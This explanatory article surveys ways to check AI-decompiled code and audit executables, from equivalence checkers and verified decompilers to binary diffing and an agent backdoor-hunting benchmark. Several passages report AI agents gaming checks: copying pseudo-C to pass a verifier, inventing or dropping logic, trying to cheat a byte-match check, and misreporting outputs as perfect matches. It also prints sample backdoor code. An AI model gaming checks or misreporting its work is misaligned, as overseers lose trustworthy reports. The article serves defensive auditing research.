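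Faultless compiles both functions into its own IR, which breaks long expressions into single operations. It then executes each function symbolically, as D-Helix does. Many symbolic tools follow every path separately, and the number of paths can double at each branch. Faultless instead merges paths where they meet again and records the result as one conditional formula.

A loop may run any number of times, so Faultless executes its body once, on unknowns that stand for the state at the start of an arbitrary iteration. It then tries a proof by induction. Two loop variables match if they start with the same value and if, whenever they are equal at the start of an iteration, they are equal at the end. Both loops must also continue under the same condition.

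Take the payments function compiled at O0, so that the pseudo-C still has a counter, and suppose that a neural decompiler changed `>` to `>=`. Both totals start at 0. Let t be the total at the start of some iteration and p the current payment. At the end of the iteration the totals are:

```
pseudo-C:         if p > limit   then t + p   else t
neural version:   if p >= limit  then t + p   else t
```

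Faultless uses the solver Z3 to look for values on which the totals differ. Many exist, such as a payment of 5 with a limit of 5, so the induction fails and Faultless cannot show that the functions return the same total. If both versions use `>`, no such values exist, and the proof covers lists of every length.

Faultless treats calls to other functions as black boxes that return an unknown value. Two calls match if they receive equal arguments, the memory those arguments point to is equal, and the calls happen under the same conditions. Faultless starts with calls that depend only on the function's own parameters, and each match lets it compare later calls that use the result. Finally, it compares the return values, the memory a caller can reach through them or the parameters, and the global variables. Every call in one version also needs a counterpart in the other. Names may differ, as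 long as each old name corresponds to exactly one new name.

Dramko and colleagues illustrate this with `hash_find`, which looks up an item in a table. The pseudo-C finds the item's position and then passes it to another function. GPT-5.5's first version replaced that call with a direct read:

```c
result = func1(*(_QWORD *)(a1 + 8), v3);   /* pseudo-C */
return table->entries[index];              /* GPT-5.5  */
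```

The function that GPT-5.5 dropped, `gap_get` in the original source, also performs some checks that the direct read omits. The direct read looks reasonable, and most readers would prefer it, but an auditor who relied on this version might have reported that the program lacked those checks. Faultless found no counterpart for the call and reported it missing. GPT-5.5 then restored it under the name `hash_table_get_entry`, and Faultless accepted the new version.

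### How often Faultless succeeds

To measure Faultless's completeness, Dramko and colleagues ran it on pairs of real source functions and their Hex-Rays pseudo-C, nearly all of which should be equivalent. At O0, Faultless proved 51.4% of 1,565 pairs equivalent, found no proof for 31.6%, and crashed on the rest. At O2, its worst level, it proved 43.1%. An older checker, codealign, never proved more than 7%. Faultless reached a verdict in under a second for about nine functions in ten. However, the experiment left out another 664 functions, many because they used features such as `goto` that Faultless does not support.

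To measure soundness, Dramko and colleagues ran Faultless on the output of Idioms for 881 ExeBench functions and compared its verdicts with ExeBench's tests. Faultless wrongly accepted five functions, which is less than 1% of the functions it accepted but about 7% of the 75 faulty functions on which it reached a verdict. The true numbers may be higher, since ExeBench's tests also miss some errors. Four of the five involved loops whose changes to memory Faultless fails to track. It currently accepts a function that sets every element of a linked list to 1 as a match for one that sets them all to 0. The researchers describe fixes for the known causes but have not yet implemented them.

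Other gaps are deliberate, but they could hide differences that a security reviewer would care about. Classical decompilers often get the width of a number wrong, so Faultless treats integers as ordinary numbers that never overflow where it can. It could therefore miss an overflow like the one SymDec caught in a buffer check. Faultless also ignores the order of calls, because it cannot determine which ones affect each other. It could therefore judge that a version that sends a buffer and then erases it matches one that erases the buffer first.

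Dramko and colleagues then used Faultless to assess GPT-5.5. They compared its output with the pseudo-C, as a reviewer would, and with the original source. When Faultless rejected a version, the model received the reason and could try again up to three times. The percentages exclude functions on which Faultless crashed.

| | Proved to match the pseudo-C | Proved to match the source |
|---|---|---|
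| O0, one attempt | 73.5% | 55.9% |
| O0, repeated prompting | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| O2, one attempt | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| O2, told to keep the loops as they are | 78.1% | 48.3% |
| O2, told to keep the loops, repeated prompting | 92.4% | 48.0% |

The instruction about loops helps because Faultless has to pair each loop in one version with a loop in the other, and it can't pair them when a model undoes the compiler's changes.

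Repeated prompting added almost 19 percentage points to the first column at O0 but only about two to the second. Some of the gain came from real corrections like the one in `hash_find`. But GPT-5.5 also copied parts of the pseudo-C back into its answer. For example, it might replace `root->left` with `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`, and in extreme cases it returned something close to the original pseudo-C. The resulting code passes the checker but is as hard for the reviewer to read as before.

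In most of the rejections that Dramko and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5's code was correct and Faultless had rejected it by mistake. Asking the model to try again in those cases can only make the code worse. A reviewer may do better to keep the rejected version, mark it as unproved, and read it alongside the pseudo-C.

### From the machine code to the pseudo-C

Faultless compares the neural version with the classical decompiler's pseudo-C, not with the executable, so it doesn't catch errors the classical decompiler made. When Ghidra mistakenly prints a test for a value below −128, Faultless would pass a neural version that repeats the mistake and fail one that restores the original test.

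Dramko and colleagues examined 30 of the rejected source and pseudo-C pairs by hand and found four in which Hex-Rays' output behaved differently from the source. If the same share held for every rejection at O0, Hex-Rays would have got roughly 4% of all the functions wrong. A sample of 30 is too small to rely on, but there is little other evidence about Hex-Rays' accuracy.

Mistakes can also happen before the decompiler produces any pseudo-C. *DSV* checked eight disassemblers on Coreutils and found errors in all of them. Ghidra, for example, decoded the bytes `49 0f a3 c8` as an instruction that tests a bit in the register `rax`, when the processor tests `r8`. Kim and colleagues found 24 previously unknown bugs in three lifters.

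Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues (2020) applied translation validation to the lifter McSema in *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters*. The slides for Dasgupta's *PhD Defence* divide the work into two phases. In the first, the team lifted single instructions and compared each result with its own earlier formal definition of what the processor does. This exposed 29 bugs, all of which McSema's developers acknowledged, according to Dasgupta's *Lifter Validation poster*.

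In the other phase, the team joined correct translations of single instructions into a reference version of each function. McSema's output can differ from the reference and still be correct, so the team ran both through optimisation passes that preserve behaviour and tend to remove such differences. If the two versions then have the same graph of operations and dependencies, they are equivalent. Comparing graphs avoids having to symbolically execute the whole function.

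The method proved the translation correct for 2,254 of 2,348 functions (96%) from an LLVM benchmark collection. An earlier version proved 93%, and when the researchers inspected the rest by hand, they found false alarms but no further bugs. The success rate rose when they tuned the order of the optimisation passes for each function. This rate is much higher than Faultless's, largely because a lifter translates one instruction at a time and keeps the program's structure. However, the proofs cover only the translation to LLVM IR, not the recovery of variables, types and loops, where Bin2Wrong found most of its bugs.

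According to *IsaBIL* (2025), Verbeek and colleagues (2022) formalised part of the x86-64 instruction set in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. They used it to verify, for a large body of code, that lifting was correct and that basic properties such as the integrity of return addresses held. Return addresses matter because a lifter normally assumes that a function returns to its caller. If the function can overwrite its stored return address, execution may continue somewhere that the control-flow graph does not show, which makes everything built on that graph unreliable. Verbeek and colleagues did not try to prove what the programs compute or whether they finish.

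Later work covers other processors. *IsaBIL* also mentions a verified ARMv8 lifter that Lam and Coughlin built in 2023 for the analysis platform BAP. BAP's lifters for other processors still depend on external validation. *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (2025) lifts RISC-V code inside a theorem prover, analyses the lifted program there, and converts the results back into theorems about the original instructions. The prover also checks the lifting, so an error in that step cannot produce a false theorem.

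### A decompiler with a proof

Until recently, nobody had a proof that went all the way from assembly to C. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides one, but only for code compiled by CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's behaviour. CompCert works through a series of intermediate languages, and DeCompCert reverses nine of its steps, starting from 64-bit ARM assembly.

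In several of the steps, an untrusted search guesses what the program looked like one level higher. A checker that has been proved correct then applies CompCert's corresponding compilation step to the guess. It accepts the guess only if the result matches the program the search started from or differs only in ways the researchers have proved harmless. A bad guess can therefore make decompilation fail but cannot lead to a wrong answer. The researchers proved the remaining steps correct directly.

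By the theorem, the assembly can do whatever the C program does, as long as the C program's behaviour is defined. Division by zero returns 0 on these processors but is undefined in C, so the theorem gives no guarantee once the program divides by zero. If a reviewer also proves that the C program never does anything undefined, the two programs are exactly equivalent. Priya and colleagues have shown how to do this on a small checksum program.

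DeCompCert succeeded on all 3,173 files tested, which came from about 2.16 million lines of C, when it was given the correct function signatures. A reviewer would not normally have those signatures. Starting from unoptimised assembly alone, it succeeded on 59.2% of files. Suggestions from the operating system's declarations and from IDA raised this to 76.1%, and further searches raised it to 82.4%. The team also tested the tool, without further changes, on newer releases of two libraries, again with the signatures. It succeeded on all 49 unoptimised files but only 7 of the 49 optimised ones.

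A wrong signature can still pass the checks if it is consistent with the rest of the program. Of 1,198 accepted files that the team could compare with the originals, only 112 had every signature right. For the others, the theorem is about an assembly program in which at least one signature was guessed wrong. The proof also starts from assembly text, so it doesn't cover disassembly.

DeCompCert's output is hard to read. It contains about four times as many tokens as the original source and 17 times as many local variable declarations, and it expresses every loop through labels and `goto`. A neural decompiler could tidy it up, but Faultless cannot yet prove that the tidy version matches DeCompCert's output, because Faultless does not accept `goto`. DeCompCert also works only on code that CompCert produced, which excludes most of the executables a reviewer will see.

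Proofs about an executable need not involve decompilation. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program from start to finish, including the standard C library. Experts guided frontier language models in building the framework. This approach doesn't require trusting a compiler, lifter or decompiler, but it does require a precise statement of what the program should do, which auditors often lack. Models are also starting to help with equivalence proofs, as in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) and *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026). They suit this work because a proof checker will catch their mistakes.

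### Getting the original bytes back

In matching decompilation, the recovered source must compile to the original bytes. This requires the original compiler and settings, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains, but no solver or formal model of the processor.

People who decompile old video games have used the method for years, and coding agents have made it much faster. *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) describes a decompilation of the snowboarding game *Snowboard Kids* in which all 2,145 functions have C code that compiles to the original machine code. The project took 84 days, while Lewis's earlier project on the game's sequel, which is about 40% larger, took 596. Agents did much of the work on the newer project, although about 5% of the successful changes needed an expert. Some of the speedup may also come from Lewis's added experience.

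*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what happened without such a check when Heumann set out to rebuild a popular first-person shooter in C++ from its executable. For the first month, three agents decompiled functions using IDA while a fourth reviewed their work. They covered about 80% of the game. The project seemed to be going well because the game started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps.

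The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used incorrect function signatures and data layouts, invented some logic, and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads of global settings with far slower table lookups. The reviewing agent accepted much of this. It had no definition of correctness, and when a worker had written a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the comment instead of checking the original game. Heumann compares the effect to an unintentional prompt injection, in which text that a model reads overrides its instructions.

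Heumann therefore added an automatic pass-or-fail check of each function against the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* summarises the rest of Heumann's account and identifies the game as the 2009 *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. The agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The remaining 16% may be right, but there is no byte-for-byte match to prove it, and the first month showed that a game can run with many wrong functions.

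Gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* reports a more controlled test on 60 functions, half from a Game Boy Advance game and half from a Nintendo 64 game, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. Conventional tools were run on each function first. If they failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had up to 12 attempts and received the compiler's errors and a list of differences after each one. The model could submit C code but could not change the build scripts or project files, which removes the easiest ways to cheat.

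Over three runs per game, the system matched 74% of the functions on average. Twelve functions never matched, and 53 of the 60 had the same result every time, so a fourth run would probably not have helped much. Nearly half of the matches that needed Claude came on its first attempt. The model often misidentified its output as a perfect match, which is a good reason to leave the comparison to a separate program.

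These rates may be too optimistic for an audit. The prompts included type definitions, the signatures of related functions, and up to five similar functions that people had already decompiled. A reviewer who starts with a stripped executable has none of these. On the other hand, the model is no longer among the strongest, and Gambiconf kept the number of attempts low to save time and money.

### What a byte match proves

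A match proves that the source, compiled that way, produces the same instructions as the executable. A reversed comparison or a dropped call would change the bytes and prevent a match. Agents usually match one function at a time, and the check then has to allow for addresses that the build fills in only at the end. A match of the whole file is stronger because it also covers those addresses and the program's data.

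The reviewer still has to trust the compiler to some extent. If the original compiler secretly added a backdoor to every program, the recovered source could match the executable perfectly when recompiled without containing the backdoor itself. Source code that relies on undefined behaviour can also match while appearing to do something different from the executable.

A match does not verify the comments any more than it verifies the names, and Heumann's reviewing agent shows how much damage a plausible comment can do. It would be sensible to delete the comments before auditing matched code.

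Some matches also explain very little. C lets programmers embed assembly in a function, so an agent could copy the original instructions into the source and get a perfect match without decompiling anything. Gambiconf expects models to try this if matching is the only goal. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, describes a milder problem, where the code contains odd constructions that serve only to trigger a compiler quirk. Lewis looks for code that a programmer of the time could plausibly have written, which has to be judged because comparing bytes cannot confirm it.

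A match also does not show that a program is harmless. If the payments function contains the planted condition, the matching source must contain it too, but the reviewer still has to notice it.

### When the original compiler is missing

Matching usually fails with the wrong compiler, as it did for Decaf with Clang. *Snowboard Kids* was compiled with IDO 5.3, a proprietary compiler for discontinued workstations. Enthusiasts had to reverse-engineer parts of it and convert it to run on modern computers before anyone could use it properly. Even then, a tiny change in the C code could make IDO assign registers completely differently. Lewis found that working out what a function did was generally easier than finding C code that made IDO produce the right bytes.

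Modern software is easier in this respect, because most of it comes from a few compilers that reviewers can download. Executables that a model wrote or rewrote directly are much harder, because there may be no compiler and no ordinary C source that would give the same bytes. Running the same model again may not give the same output either, as happened with the translated GPU kernels. For such programs, reviewers have to compare behaviour instead, using methods such as symbolic execution or generated inputs, which work no matter what produced the original.

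## What can comparing two executables show?

A reviewer who can compare an executable with a second one can often avoid reading most of the first. If the two programs share 990 of their 1,000 functions, the reviewer should start with the other ten.

Auditors can get a second executable by rebuilding the program from the source its supplier claims to have used. Comparing the two can expose code that the supplier's build added. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, a script in the release archive extracted malicious machine code from test files and linked it into the library. Readers of the ordinary source files would not have seen that code.

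An auditor can also compare a new version with one that has already passed an audit, and then review only what changed. An AI agent asked to fix one bug may have rewritten code elsewhere, and the comparison will show this even if the agent's summary leaves it out.

Two models can also write the same program separately from one specification. If the two programs give different results on the same input, at least one of them has a mistake or the specification is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the programs are correct, because both models can make the same mistake.

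### Identical bytes and reproducible builds

Comparing bytes is the simplest method. If every byte is the same, the programs behave the same way in the same environment, and the auditor needs no further analysis. A difference is much harder to interpret. The planted condition in the payments function takes only eight bytes, but it moves the code after it and changes many addresses elsewhere, as a harmless eight-byte change would.

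Ordinary builds often produce different bytes from the same source. The build tools may record the date or folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. To make a build reproducible, developers fix the compiler version and settings, replace the date with a constant and sort the files. Anyone can then rebuild the program and check that it exactly matches the distributed executable. If the two match and the compiler is trustworthy, the auditor can work from the source and avoid decompilation errors.

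This is practical for a large share of open-source software. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) analysed more than 709,000 builds from the collection of Nix, a package manager designed to control what goes into each build. Between 69% and 91% of packages were reproducible byte for byte from 2017 to 2023. Build dates stored in the output caused about 15% of the failures.

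Older software is harder to reproduce. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, rebuilt its packages in 2021, and *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) found that no package from before 2018 matched. It is therefore safer to rebuild software when it arrives, or at least to save the build environment.

When a model translates the source directly, as with the GPU kernels, the supplier could make the build reproducible by saving the model's output and treating that as the source. The auditor would then have to read PTX instead of Triton.

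### When the compiler is compromised

Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why clean source code may not be enough. Suppose an attacker adds two rules to a compiler's source. One inserts a backdoor into the login program when the compiler compiles it. The other inserts both rules when the compiler compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes the rules from the source.

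From then on, the clean compiler source produces a compromised compiler, which adds a backdoor to the clean login program. Both builds can be reproducible because everyone who repeats them uses the same compromised compiler.

In 2005 David A. Wheeler proposed a test called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T:

```
stage1 = source of A, compiled with T
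stage2 = source of A, compiled with stage1
test:    is stage2 identical to A?
```

T and A generate different machine code, so stage1's bytes will differ from A's. But stage1 is compiled from A's source, so it should behave like an untampered copy of A. When stage1 compiles that source, it should produce the same bytes that an untampered A would. If A contains Thompson's rules and T does not insert them, stage2 will lack them and the test will fail.

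The test assumes that T compiles A's source correctly and does not contain the same attack. T may have other faults as long as they don't affect this compilation. The auditor also needs A's exact source and build settings, a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and a computer that doesn't hide differences. In the simplest version, A must also have been compiled by itself. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation gives a formal proof and applies the method to several compilers, including GCC.

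If A passes the test, it corresponds to its source, but that source could still contain a backdoor, so somebody has to read it. Claude agents wrote a compiler for about $20,000, which suggests that second compilers are becoming cheaper. A compiler written by the same model as the suspect compiler would be a poor choice for T.

### Matching functions by structure

When the bytes differ, the auditor needs to know which functions changed. BinDiff (2004) and Diaphora, an open-source plug-in for IDA, match functions largely by their structure.

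BinDiff's original method describes each function by the number of nodes in its control-flow graph, the number of arrows between them, and the number of calls it makes to other functions. For the payments function these are 6, 8 and 0. If only one function in each program has those numbers, BinDiff pairs those two functions. It then works outwards through the graph of which functions call which. The callers of two matched functions probably correspond too, as do the functions they call, so BinDiff looks for more pairs within these small groups. A combination of numbers that is common in the whole program may be unique within a group. Diaphora stores similar features in a database and applies many additional rules, some of which compare pseudo-C.

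The planted condition would change the payments function's numbers to 7, 10 and 0, so a comparison with an audited version should list the function as modified. The auditor would then have to explain a few instructions instead of searching the whole program.

Comparing two executables works best when both were built by the same compiler with the same settings. According to *Towards an Oracle for Binary Decomposition Under Compilation Variance* (2025), different compilers and optimisation levels produce call graphs with different structures, partly because they inline different functions. One function in the first program may then correspond to parts of several functions in the second.

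### Learned similarity

Machine-learning tools try to recognise a function despite such changes. They turn each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, and learn to give similar vectors to different compilations of the same source. A common way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

```
similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. jTrans (2022) processes assembly with a language model that also accounts for where jumps lead. CLAP (2024) also processes assembly, but was trained partly on descriptions in ordinary language. HermesSim turns a function's intermediate representation into a graph of operations and their dependencies.

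In *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared nine tools, including DEJINA, a model they trained on pseudo-C. For each of 1,000 functions, they had every tool search 10,000 candidates for another compilation of the same function. The table shows how often four of the tools ranked the correct candidate first.

| | Different optimisation level, no inlining | Different optimisation level | Different compiler | Different level, compiler and word size |
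|---|---|---|---|---|
| jTrans | 56.9% | 50.3% | 50.9% | 31.1% |
| CLAP | 83.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| HermesSim | 94.6% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 84.3% |
| DEJINA | 95.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% | 86.9% |

The last three columns cover builds that allow inlining, as most real builds do. Word size means whether a build is 32-bit or 64-bit. The two strongest tools analyse lifted or decompiled code instead of raw assembly. In more than 80% of their failures across optimisation levels, the two builds had inlined different code into the same function.

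Accuracy also drops when there are more candidates. When the researchers also varied the type of processor, DEJINA ranked the right function first 84.7% of the time among 10,000 candidates and 77.8% among 100,000. Scores also vary between benchmarks. In *EXHIB*, Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) tested HermesSim on the same mix of changes as in the last column of the table, and it ranked the right function first only 61% of the time.

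All these tests compare builds of the same source code. To test code written by different people, Fan and colleagues collected C solutions to programming-contest problems and counted two solutions to the same problem as a match. They measured AUC, the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. HermesSim had scored 0.97 or more when only the compiler and its settings changed, but it fell to 0.70 on the contest programs. The best of the nine models tested on these programs reached 0.86, and none ranked a correct match first more than 34% of the time.

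Two AI-written programs for one specification are likely to differ in the same way. An auditor could therefore learn little from a low similarity score about whether the programs behave the same, and would have to compare what they do.

### A permission check that differs by one byte

A high score can be just as misleading. Suppose a program gives each user a role from 0 (guest) to 3 (administrator). Owners can delete their own files, and administrators can delete anyone's:

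```c
int may_delete(int role, int user, int owner)
{
    if (user == owner)
        return 1;
    return role >= 3;
}
```

In the next version, somebody changes the last line to `return role >= 2;`, which lets moderators (role 2) delete everyone's files. The original could compile to these 18 bytes:

```
 0   b8 01 00 00 00   mov   eax, 1
 5   39 d6            cmp   esi, edx
 7   74 08            je    11
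 9   31 c0            xor   eax, eax
 b   83 ff 02         cmp   edi, 2
 e   0f 9f c0         setg  al
11   c3               ret
```

The compiler has replaced "at least 3" with "greater than 2". In the new version, the byte `02` at position d becomes `01`, and everything else stays the same.

Seventeen of the 18 bytes match, which is 94%. Both control-flow graphs have three nodes and three arrows, and the same kinds of instructions appear in the same order. Some learned tools would find no difference, because a common preparation step that Pang and colleagues describe replaces constants with a placeholder, making the two versions identical before they reach the model. This step helps a tool recognise the same function in different builds, but here it removes the only evidence of the change.

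The benchmarks would not reveal this problem either, because Shi et al. and Fan et al. both excluded functions with fewer than five nodes, and permission checks are often that small.

Similarity tools have the same difficulty with real vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues searched about 3.7 million functions from the software of routers and other devices for copies of 54 vulnerable functions. They then checked by hand 500 matches in which the tools had found the right function. Only 280 (56%) were vulnerable. The rest were versions that predated the flaw or included a fix for it.

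A similarity score helps in deciding which functions to compare, but even a perfect score does not show that two functions are equivalent. Pang and colleagues' survey suggests that researchers have paid much more attention to finding similar code than to examining the differences. Of the 246 papers it covers on AI and executables, 37 are mainly about code similarity and only four are mainly about comparing versions.

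### Finding an input that separates two versions

Symbolic comparison, which D-Helix and SymDec also use, treats `role`, `user` and `owner` as unknowns. The two versions of `may_delete` agree whenever the user owns the file, so the solver only has to satisfy this condition:

```
user ≠ owner   and   (role > 2) ≠ (role > 1)
```

One answer from the solver is the input role 2, user 7 and owner 8, for which the old version returns 0 and the new one returns 1. The auditor can run both executables on that input to confirm the difference without trusting the solver.

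For longer functions, the tool explores the paths through each version and records the condition for taking each path. It then takes one path from each version and asks the solver for an input x such that:

```
P(x)  and  Q(x)  and  old(x) ≠ new(x)
```

P and Q are the conditions for the two paths, and `old(x)` and `new(x)` are the results. Differential symbolic execution, which Person and colleagues introduced in 2008, saves time by focusing on code that changed between versions.

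Most updates are supposed to change something, so strict equivalence is often the wrong test. SymDiff, which Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2012), in *SymDiff*, presented as a tool for several programming languages, translates both versions into a language made for verification. According to Microsoft's *SymDiff differential program verifier*, users can also state how the two versions should be related. For the permission check, an auditor might require:

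```
new(role, user, owner) = 1   implies   old(role, user, owner) = 1
```

This would let an update make the check stricter but not looser. The weakened version fails on the input above. Dramko and colleagues point out that SymDiff cannot fully handle loops. It has to unroll them to a fixed depth or rewrite them as recursive functions.

Other tools, such as *cozy* (Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, 2025), work directly on executables. In one example, a database program lets only root users delete data. The program joins the command, role and data into one string, separated by semicolons, and later splits it at the semicolons. A guest who enters the command `DELETE;root` is therefore treated as root. The first attempted fix rejects any string with more than two semicolons. The tool confirmed that this fix stops the attack, but also produced a legitimate request that the fix rejects because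 the data to be stored contains a semicolon.

VeriBin (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a patch preserves a program's existing behavior. The patched function may reject more inputs than the original, but it must not accept new ones, so the weakened permission check would fail. For every input it still accepts, the patched function must return the same value, write the same data outside the function and make the same calls.

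The researchers tested VeriBin on 86 pairs of original and patched executables. It classified 93% correctly and accepted no unsafe patches. It took about 22 minutes on average, and an analyst sometimes had to answer questions, such as whether two different functions do the same job. VeriBin is designed for patches that modify existing functions, not for updates that add or remove functions, so it suits small fixes better than large rewrites by an agent. A patch can also count as safe without fixing the vulnerability it was written for.

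A symbolic search can run out of time, so SymDec reports whether it finished the comparison or only found no difference in the part it covered. In somewhat more than half of the 960 tasks in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the final version passed the tests and a completed comparison found no differences. These tasks involved single functions, and whole programs are much harder.

### Language models that explain an update

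Even a correct list of changed functions can be too long to read. Language models can summarise the changes and suggest which ones deserve attention. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (2025) argues for giving models pseudo-C instead of assembly, because pseudo-C restores conditions and variable types. The paper's example is a Linux patch that prevents an overflow by making a buffer larger.

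Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, built a complete system for checking updates. Ghidriff, a comparison tool based on Ghidra, removes the functions that match exactly. A language model summarises each of the others and rates it as none, low, medium or high in five categories. B is how sensitive its behaviour is, and R is how sensitive the resources it uses are. C, I and A are its possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system converts the ratings to numbers and combines them:

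```
S = 1 - (1 - B)(1 - R)
M = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)
score = 5.3 S + 6.1 M, rounded up to one decimal place (0 if M = 0)
```

For example, if the model rates a function that sends passwords over the network as medium for B (0.35), high for R (0.6), high for C (0.56) and none for the rest, then S is 0.74, M is 0.56 and the score is 7.4. The system gives the functions with the highest scores, usually five, to a model that decides whether the update is malicious.

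Udeshi and colleagues tested this on 98 updates of six open-source programs. They used each update as released and in three altered versions, one with ransomware, one with a remote-control program and one with software for attacking servers. With GPT-5 mini and the program's list of announced changes, the system caught 64% of the malicious updates (recall), and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious (precision). Recall was only 41% for the archiving program tar. The researchers used small models at a low reasoning setting to limit costs, so today's best models would probably do better.

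The precision is high partly because three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The figures imply about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates. If only one update in a thousand were malicious, that rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every malicious update received. When the model flags an update, an auditor would need to examine the functions before concluding that the update is malicious.

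The system also looks for sensitive behaviour, which a subtle change like the one in the payments function may not involve. If the model rated that function's effect on integrity as low and everything else as none, the function would score 1.4. The median score for harmless functions was as high as 4.0 with some models, so the payments function would be unlikely to reach the top five.

The results on the XZ backdoor were better. The comparison contained 79 changed functions, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ranked malicious ones among their top five. GPT-5 judged the update malicious whether it used its own summaries or GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini called the update benign when it used its own summaries, although they described the suspicious behaviour. The attack was widely publicised before these models came out, which may have helped them.

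### The baseline has to be sound

Each of these comparisons depends on what the executable is compared with. If an auditor missed the planted condition in an earlier version of the payments function, every later version will match. Ghidriff would remove the function before passing the code to the language model, and VeriBin would accept a patch that left the condition in place. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the compromised release archive would also have reproduced the backdoor, because the archive included the script that inserted it. To notice the extra script, an auditor would have had to build from the project's public repository or compare the repository's files with the archive's.

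A change elsewhere can also alter what an unchanged function does. If `may_delete` read the minimum role from a table instead of using a constant, an attacker could weaken the check by changing the table, and a tool that compares only functions would miss the change. The comparison therefore has to include stored data, settings and libraries.

An attacker who controls several releases can spread a backdoor across them. One update might add an unused parameter, another a table entry, and a third the condition that connects them, with a plausible reason for each. Comparing a new version with the last fully audited version is therefore better than comparing it with the release just before it.

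## Do AI agents and people find planted faults in executables?

Without a trustworthy earlier version to compare with, a reviewer has to find a planted fault in the executable alone. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this. Its benchmark, BinaryAudit, uses backdoors planted by hand in real programs.

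### Backdoors in open-source servers

The team, from the software company Quesma, worked with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. They chose three servers written in C (the web server lighttpd, the network server dnsmasq and the remote-login server Dropbear) and Sozu, a load balancer written in Rust. They added backdoors, compiled the programs and stripped them.

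An agent receives the executable along with Ghidra, Radare2 (another open-source analysis tool) and some standard utilities. An agent that reports a backdoor also has to give the starting address of the function containing it, so it can't pass by answering "yes" every time. In a few tasks, the agent instead receives three executables and has to say which of them contain backdoors, without giving addresses. These tasks were no easier, although the team had expected them to be.

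In one task, the planted code checked each web request for an undocumented header, `X-Forwarded-Debug`, and ran its contents as a command. Claude Opus 4.5 found the code within five minutes. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing, so it listed the outside functions that each library uses. One library used `popen`, which runs commands. The model traced that call to a single function, decompiled the function and checked that the main program used it.

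The model also had some help from the function's original name, `li_check_debug_header`, which was still in the library. The model's output described a "debug header" function calling `popen` as a classic backdoor pattern. Without the name, the model would have had to identify this pattern from the code alone.

The backdoor in dnsmasq was just as blunt. Among other jobs, dnsmasq gives devices their network addresses, and the devices' requests can carry numbered options. The team invented a meaning for option 224. In outline, the planted code does this:

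```c
opt = find_option(packet, 224);
if (opt) {
    copy_text(command, opt);
    execl("/bin/sh", "sh", "-c", command, NULL);
}
```

Claude Opus 4.6 found the text `/bin/sh` in dnsmasq, traced it to the right function and saw the call that runs the command. It assumed that the call belonged to a legitimate feature, which runs a script chosen by the administrator when dnsmasq assigns an address, and never returned to it. The model had not checked where the command came from. Tracing one argument backwards would have shown that it came from a packet sent by another device.

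These programs often have hundreds or thousands of functions, and a backdoor may take up a dozen lines. Grabowski and colleagues found that agents often decompiled functions at random or searched for obvious keywords, instead of starting with the code that handles network input. Some used up their context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) on harmless libraries. Agents also had more trouble with large files and backdoors that imitated legitimate access.

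The benchmark leaves out programs written in Go because the free tools could not handle them. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load Caddy, a 50 MB web server, and then gave incorrect results. Radare2 took six minutes and produced poor code. IDA Pro loaded the same file in five minutes and gave output good enough for manual analysis, so an auditor may do better on Go with a commercial decompiler than with the free tools.

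### Detection rates and false alarms

Claude Opus 4.6 led at the launch in February 2026, finding the backdoor in 49% of attempts. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* now ranks 26 models, including these:

| Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% |
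| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 18% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, default effort | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, default effort | 2% |

GPT-5.2-Codex found five times as many backdoors at its highest reasoning setting as at its default, for a little under four times the cost per run. The newest OpenAI model in the ranking is GPT-5.4, which predates GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

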